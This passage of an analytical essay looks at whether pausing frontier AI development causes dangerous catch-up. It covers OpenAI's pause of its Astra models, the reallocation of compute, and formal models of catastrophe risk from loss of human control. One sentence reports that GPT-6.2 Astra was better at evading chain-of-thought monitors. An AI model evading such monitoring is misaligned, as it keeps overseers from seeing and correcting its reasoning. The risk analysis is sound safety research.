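| Hold on OpenAI's largest run | up to 39 days | 19% | 34% | 52% | 1.6 |

A two-week pause adds at most 16% to the next step, even at the fastest growth rate. That rebound is about half a point on the index, too far below the measurement error to detect.

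On August 7, OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra model after finding that it might be capable of serious cyberattacks. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The effect was probably smaller than this figure suggests, because most of the chips did not sit idle. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

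A developer that leaves a chip idle during a pause can still use the chip afterwards, but it can't recover the lost time. When OpenAI moved chips to other models, its researchers could at least learn from the work. New chips kept arriving, but they could not add much to the stock in two weeks.

OpenAI also lifted its September restrictions only in part. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company will train its most capable models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards. The DNA halt of 1974 ended similarly, with continuing rules replacing a complete stop.

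The new monitoring also has an ongoing overhead, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the models it covers. If that overhead applied to a whole training run, the same chips would do about 17% less useful work, equivalent to losing about six weeks of growth at 5x a year. This is an upper estimate, since the monitoring does not cover every part of training. But it suggests that lasting safeguards could reduce the next step by more than a two-week pause could enlarge it.

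### What OpenAI released afterwards

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after its summer pause. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, one less than Epoch AI's earlier estimate. Astra's score is four points above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two above that of Claude Fable 5.1. Neither gap is unusually large, and the release is a poor test of whether progress rebounds after a pause. OpenAI was already evaluating Astra in early August, so it had probably done most of the training before the pause.

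OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 47 days after training resumed. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis scored it five points above GPT-6 Astra and ranked it second to Claude Fable 5.2. That index uses a different scale from Epoch AI's, so their points are not comparable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests showed a gain of 5.2 percentage points on multi-step professional assignments at less than a third of the cost.

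In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra among the top two models on Epoch AI's index. At the recent rate, scores on that index would rise about three points in the 75 days between the two Astra releases even without any catch-up. These results don't point to a sudden leap, but they can't rule out a small rebound, because it isn't clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra came from the run that OpenAI restarted in August.

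The canceled release of GPT-6.1 Astra probably did more to enlarge the step customers saw, since they went straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI did release the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored only two points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. The Astra releases were about 75 days apart and the Sol releases about 49, which explains part of the difference in step size. Because OpenAI had trained and tested GPT-6.1 Astra, its researchers faced a smaller step than the public did.

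Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the canceled release together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If the company had been able to return to its old trend immediately after each setback, it would have lost almost nothing. He argues that slower, steadier development might avoid such setbacks and reach the same capability just as soon.

GPT-6.2 Astra made a modest gain in overall scores. It was nevertheless the first model OpenAI released publicly that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to OpenAI's safety report, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading systems that monitor a model's written reasoning.

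## Is a pause followed by fast catch-up more dangerous than steady growth?

A pause followed by fast catch-up can be more or less dangerous than steady growth, depending on where the danger comes from. It is worse if researchers need time with strong AI systems to learn how to make them safe, or if danger rises faster than the speed of growth. It can be better if the main danger comes from having strong systems in use, because developers then spend less time at each dangerous level. In the most detailed model of the question, an early pause lowers the risk whether or not safety research works, but the model relies on guesses.

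### Time with stronger models

The informal argument against a pause is that it gives safety researchers more months with existing models, but the fast catch-up that follows leaves them fewer months with stronger models, which may be more useful. Stronger models show failures that weaker ones don't, and researchers can test their methods on systems closer to the ones they will have to control. Stronger models can also do some of the research. Amodei argued in September that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

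RobertM replies that only a very fast catch-up would reduce the time researchers have with the strongest models. A pause also adds time overall, because those models arrive no earlier than they would have without it.

Even a milder speed-up after a pause leaves researchers less time with strong models. As in the argument for moving early, the question is how much more useful a month with stronger models is than a month with existing ones. Suppose the final approach to superhuman AI takes 24 months without a pause and 18 months after a 12-month pause. Researchers gain 12 months with existing models and lose six with stronger ones, so the pause is a bad trade only if a month with stronger models is worth more than twice as much as a month with existing ones. If the approach still takes 21 months after the pause, researchers lose only three months with stronger models, and each would have to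 be worth more than four times as much.

### State hazard and step hazard

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds the danger from the AIs themselves to this comparison. The paper uses the same basic model as Gan's work on races between labs. It covers the climb from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. The danger again consists of state hazard, which is the risk per month of having an AI of a given capability in use, and step hazard, which is the risk per unit of capability gained.

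The distinction goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord calls step hazard "transition risk".

If safety research achieves nothing, the total hazard of the climb is

H = sum over capability levels of (state hazard × months at that level + step hazard),

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Speed affects only the state hazard. A developer that climbs twice as fast spends half as long at each level and halves that part of the total.

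### Why growing compute speeds up the climb

In Gan's model, the speed of progress at any capability level is

speed = research productivity at that level × √(compute used for research).

Compute doubles every six months, even during a pause, so its square root doubles every 12 months. If a pause makes a developer reach a level *d* months later, the developer therefore crosses that level 2^(d/12) times as fast. After a one-year pause, it resumes at twice the speed.

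The advantage shrinks as the developer catches up. Reaching a given level takes a fixed amount of research, and the amount done by month *t* is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. A 12-month pause at the start costs one unit on this scale, which the developer has to make up later. If it would have reached a level in month *t* without a pause, it now does so in month *t′*, where

2^(t′/12) = 2^(t/12) + 1.

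The table applies this formula to Gan's scenario, in which the climb takes 18 months at full speed.

| Share of the climb completed | Month reached without a pause | Month reached with a 12-month pause | Speed compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 12.0 | 2.0x |
| 25% | 11.0 | 18.4 | 1.5x |
| 50% | 15.1 | 21.1 | 1.4x |
| 75% | 17.0 | 22.5 | 1.4x |
| End | 18.0 | 23.2 | 1.4x |

After the pause, the climb takes 11.2 months instead of 18, so the developer recovers 6.8 of the 12 months it lost. The second half of the climb, which covers the strongest models, takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

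### If safety research achieves nothing

Gan isolates the effect of catch-up by assuming that safety research never reduces the risk. Under that assumption, a pause can only change how long developers spend at each level, not make anyone better prepared.

A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk. The first model in the sequence has a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so waiting a year adds 0.0282 to the total hazard, while moving through the later, more dangerous levels faster subtracts 0.201.

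| | No pause | 12-month pause at the start |
|---|---|---|
| State hazard while waiting | 0 | 0.028 |
| State hazard during the climb | 0.693 | 0.492 |
| Step hazard | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Total hazard | 1.386 | 1.213 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 70.3% |

The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points. A later pause reduces the risk by about as much during the remaining growth, but the developer has a more dangerous model during the pause. The two effects cancel out if the pause begins at month 12.8. Any later pause raises the risk, by 7.7 percentage points if it begins at month 15.

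These figures follow from a set of judgments, including the same 18 months and 75% as in the race model, and Gan states that they are not estimates. If the climb takes 36 months at full speed, the same pause lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points. If the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 25%, the reduction is about 2.7 points.

Whether the pause raises or lowers risk also depends on where in the climb the danger lies. Gan places three-quarters of it in the second half, so a developer adds little risk by waiting at the bottom and avoids a lot by moving quickly through the top. If state hazard were the same at every level, the pause would raise the risk, because the developer would finish 5.2 months later and face the same monthly danger throughout.

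### If safety research works

In Gan's main scenario, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan chose this figure, which nobody has measured, to match another AI Futures Project judgment, that careful regulation could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

Extra time now has value, and fast catch-up looks worse. The next table compares it with two slower ways to scale up. All three delay the developer by up to about a year, and the two that include a pause move the freed research compute into safety work.

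| | Safety research achieves nothing | Safety research works |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no pause | 75% | 75% |
| 12-month pause, then fast catch-up | 70% | 20% |
| 12-month pause, then the original pace | 76% | 15% |
| Steady slowdown that ends 12 months late | 80% | 16% |

Fast catch-up is the safest of the three slower options if safety research is useless, and the most dangerous if that research works. The steady slowdown is only roughly comparable with the pauses, because it gives safety research a quarter of all compute throughout the climb, while the pauses give it more than half for one year and 5% afterwards. In the right-hand column, all three options are still far safer than not slowing down. In this model, the prospect of catch-up is a reason to limit the pace after a pause, but not to avoid pausing.

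How developers use their chips during the pause matters more than how fast they climb afterwards. The next table uses Gan's formulas to show how much safety knowledge each path ends with, measured in months of ordinary safety research at the start of the climb. The last column assumes that the productivity of safety research triples as models improve.

| | Constant productivity | Productivity triples |
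|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18.0 | 24.7 |
| Pause with all compute serving customers | 17.2 | 21.9 |
| Pause with the usual amount of safety research | 23.2 | 27.9 |
| Pause with freed compute moved to safety | 37.1 | 41.8 |

The informal argument against a pause holds in the second row, where researchers learn at half their usual rate during the pause, mainly from watching models in use, and then have less time for the climb. They finish with slightly less knowledge than if nobody had paused. In the other two kinds of pause, they finish with more, even when strong models make their work three times as productive.

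Stronger models can still be a reason to pause later. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause that includes extra safety research, after which development resumes at its original pace. Starting immediately is best if knowledge from weak models keeps its full value, even when productivity triples. If productivity triples and half of that knowledge becomes obsolete by the end of the climb, the best start is month 9.2. Waiting until then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The gain is small, and to get it a developer has to judge the date correctly while progress accelerates.

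### If danger rises faster than speed

All these results assume that monthly step hazard is proportional to speed, which is why catching up leaves the total hazard unchanged. If the hazard grew more than proportionally with speed, catching up could add risk. Gan cites a paper by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for this caveat.

Suppose one developer gains one unit of capability a month for ten months, while another pauses for five months and then gains two units a month for five. If the monthly hazard is 0.01 × speed, each accumulates a total hazard of 0.10. If it is 0.01 × speed², the steady developer still accumulates 0.10 (10 × 0.01), but the one that paused accumulates 0.20 (5 × 0.04).

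The same change reverses Gan's result for useless safety research. If step hazard rises with the square of speed, and is unchanged for a developer that never pauses, the 12-month pause adds about 0.29 to the total step hazard. This outweighs the net saving of 0.17 in state hazard, so the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 78% instead of falling to 70%. The pause breaks even if step hazard rises with roughly the 1.6th power of speed. No one knows the true power, but there are two reasons to think it is above one: during a fast climb, researchers have less time to study each model, and governments have less time to react.

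If large untested steps are especially dangerous, that is another reason to expect danger to rise faster than speed. Capability rises continuously in Gan's model, with no separate AI models to train and study. A real developer that climbs twice as fast on Gan's capability scale but still trains a model every quarter takes steps twice as large. It could keep its steps the same size by training models twice as often, but it would then have half as long to study each one.

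*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. It argues that stagnation is unsafe once any risky technology exists, because the danger continues for as long as people live with that technology. It also argues that faster growth can bring protective technology sooner and make society rich enough to spend more on safety.

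That conclusion does not directly apply to catch-up after an AI pause. In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an acceleration that affects all sectors alike, while a developer catching up accelerates AI in particular. A few months of faster progress would also give society little time to become richer and spend the money on protection.

### Bostrom's case for a late pause

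Unlike Gan's model, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts the people alive today who will die during a delay. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and he argues that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to reach the capability for artificial general intelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

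This late, brief pause is nearly the opposite of Gan's early pause. Gan's developer keeps using its current model while it waits, which makes a late pause dangerous. Bostrom's developer has not yet fully deployed its system, so waiting could be safer. A later pause can be worth more than an early one in one of Bostrom's models, as it can in Gan's case where productivity rises and knowledge becomes obsolete. A brief pause also leaves little time for chips to accumulate. At Gan's growth rate, compute would increase only 1.26-fold in two months.

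Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Gan points out that Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about the end of an international agreement.

Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. He considers only people who already exist, and in his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside the question of how to minimize existential risk. For someone who also cares about future generations, a catastrophe would be much worse, and there is less reason to hurry. The statistician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls such accelerationism "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

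### How growing compute weakens a mutual pause

Chips that accumulate during a pause can also create danger before it ends. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) imagines two rival countries that have both stopped capability research but keep adding compute. If one secretly resumes, the other has to discover this and respond before it loses its lead. The longer both have paused, the more compute the cheater can use and the less time the other has to respond.

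In the example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. It would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because 81% of its initial progress comes from methods that spread from the leader, and this contribution shrinks as the gap closes. The rest comes from its own research, which speeds up as compute grows. The table shows how the time to catch up changes during a 36-month mutual pause.

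| Month in which the follower secretly resumes | Months until it catches up | Could an agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | No |

The capability gap between the two countries is the same in every row. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but if the follower resumed at month 12, inspectors would find out after it had caught up.

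The last column depends on the cost of monitoring. To deter cheating, the expected number of detections per month must be at least

0.383 / months until the follower catches up.

The 0.383 measures the temptation to cheat. At the start, a 32% chance of discovering a secret program in time is enough to deter cheating, because a country that is caught loses the benefits of cooperation and ends up in a race. As the time to respond shrinks, monitoring must become more intensive. At month 18.9, the time the follower would need to catch up falls below 6.89 months, and from then on the monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

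The date comes from payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold through month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, neither country would sign. Verified commitments to equal safety research would extend the original date to month 25.5, because they make cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the last workable date comes earlier, at month 10.9.

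Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is a decisive win. In the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months still reaches the end of the climb first, at month 39.6, so overtaking it would be decisive only if a short-lived lead were valuable in itself. But rivals that are more alike have less time to respond. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything, which is too fast for an agreement to begin at the original monitoring cost.
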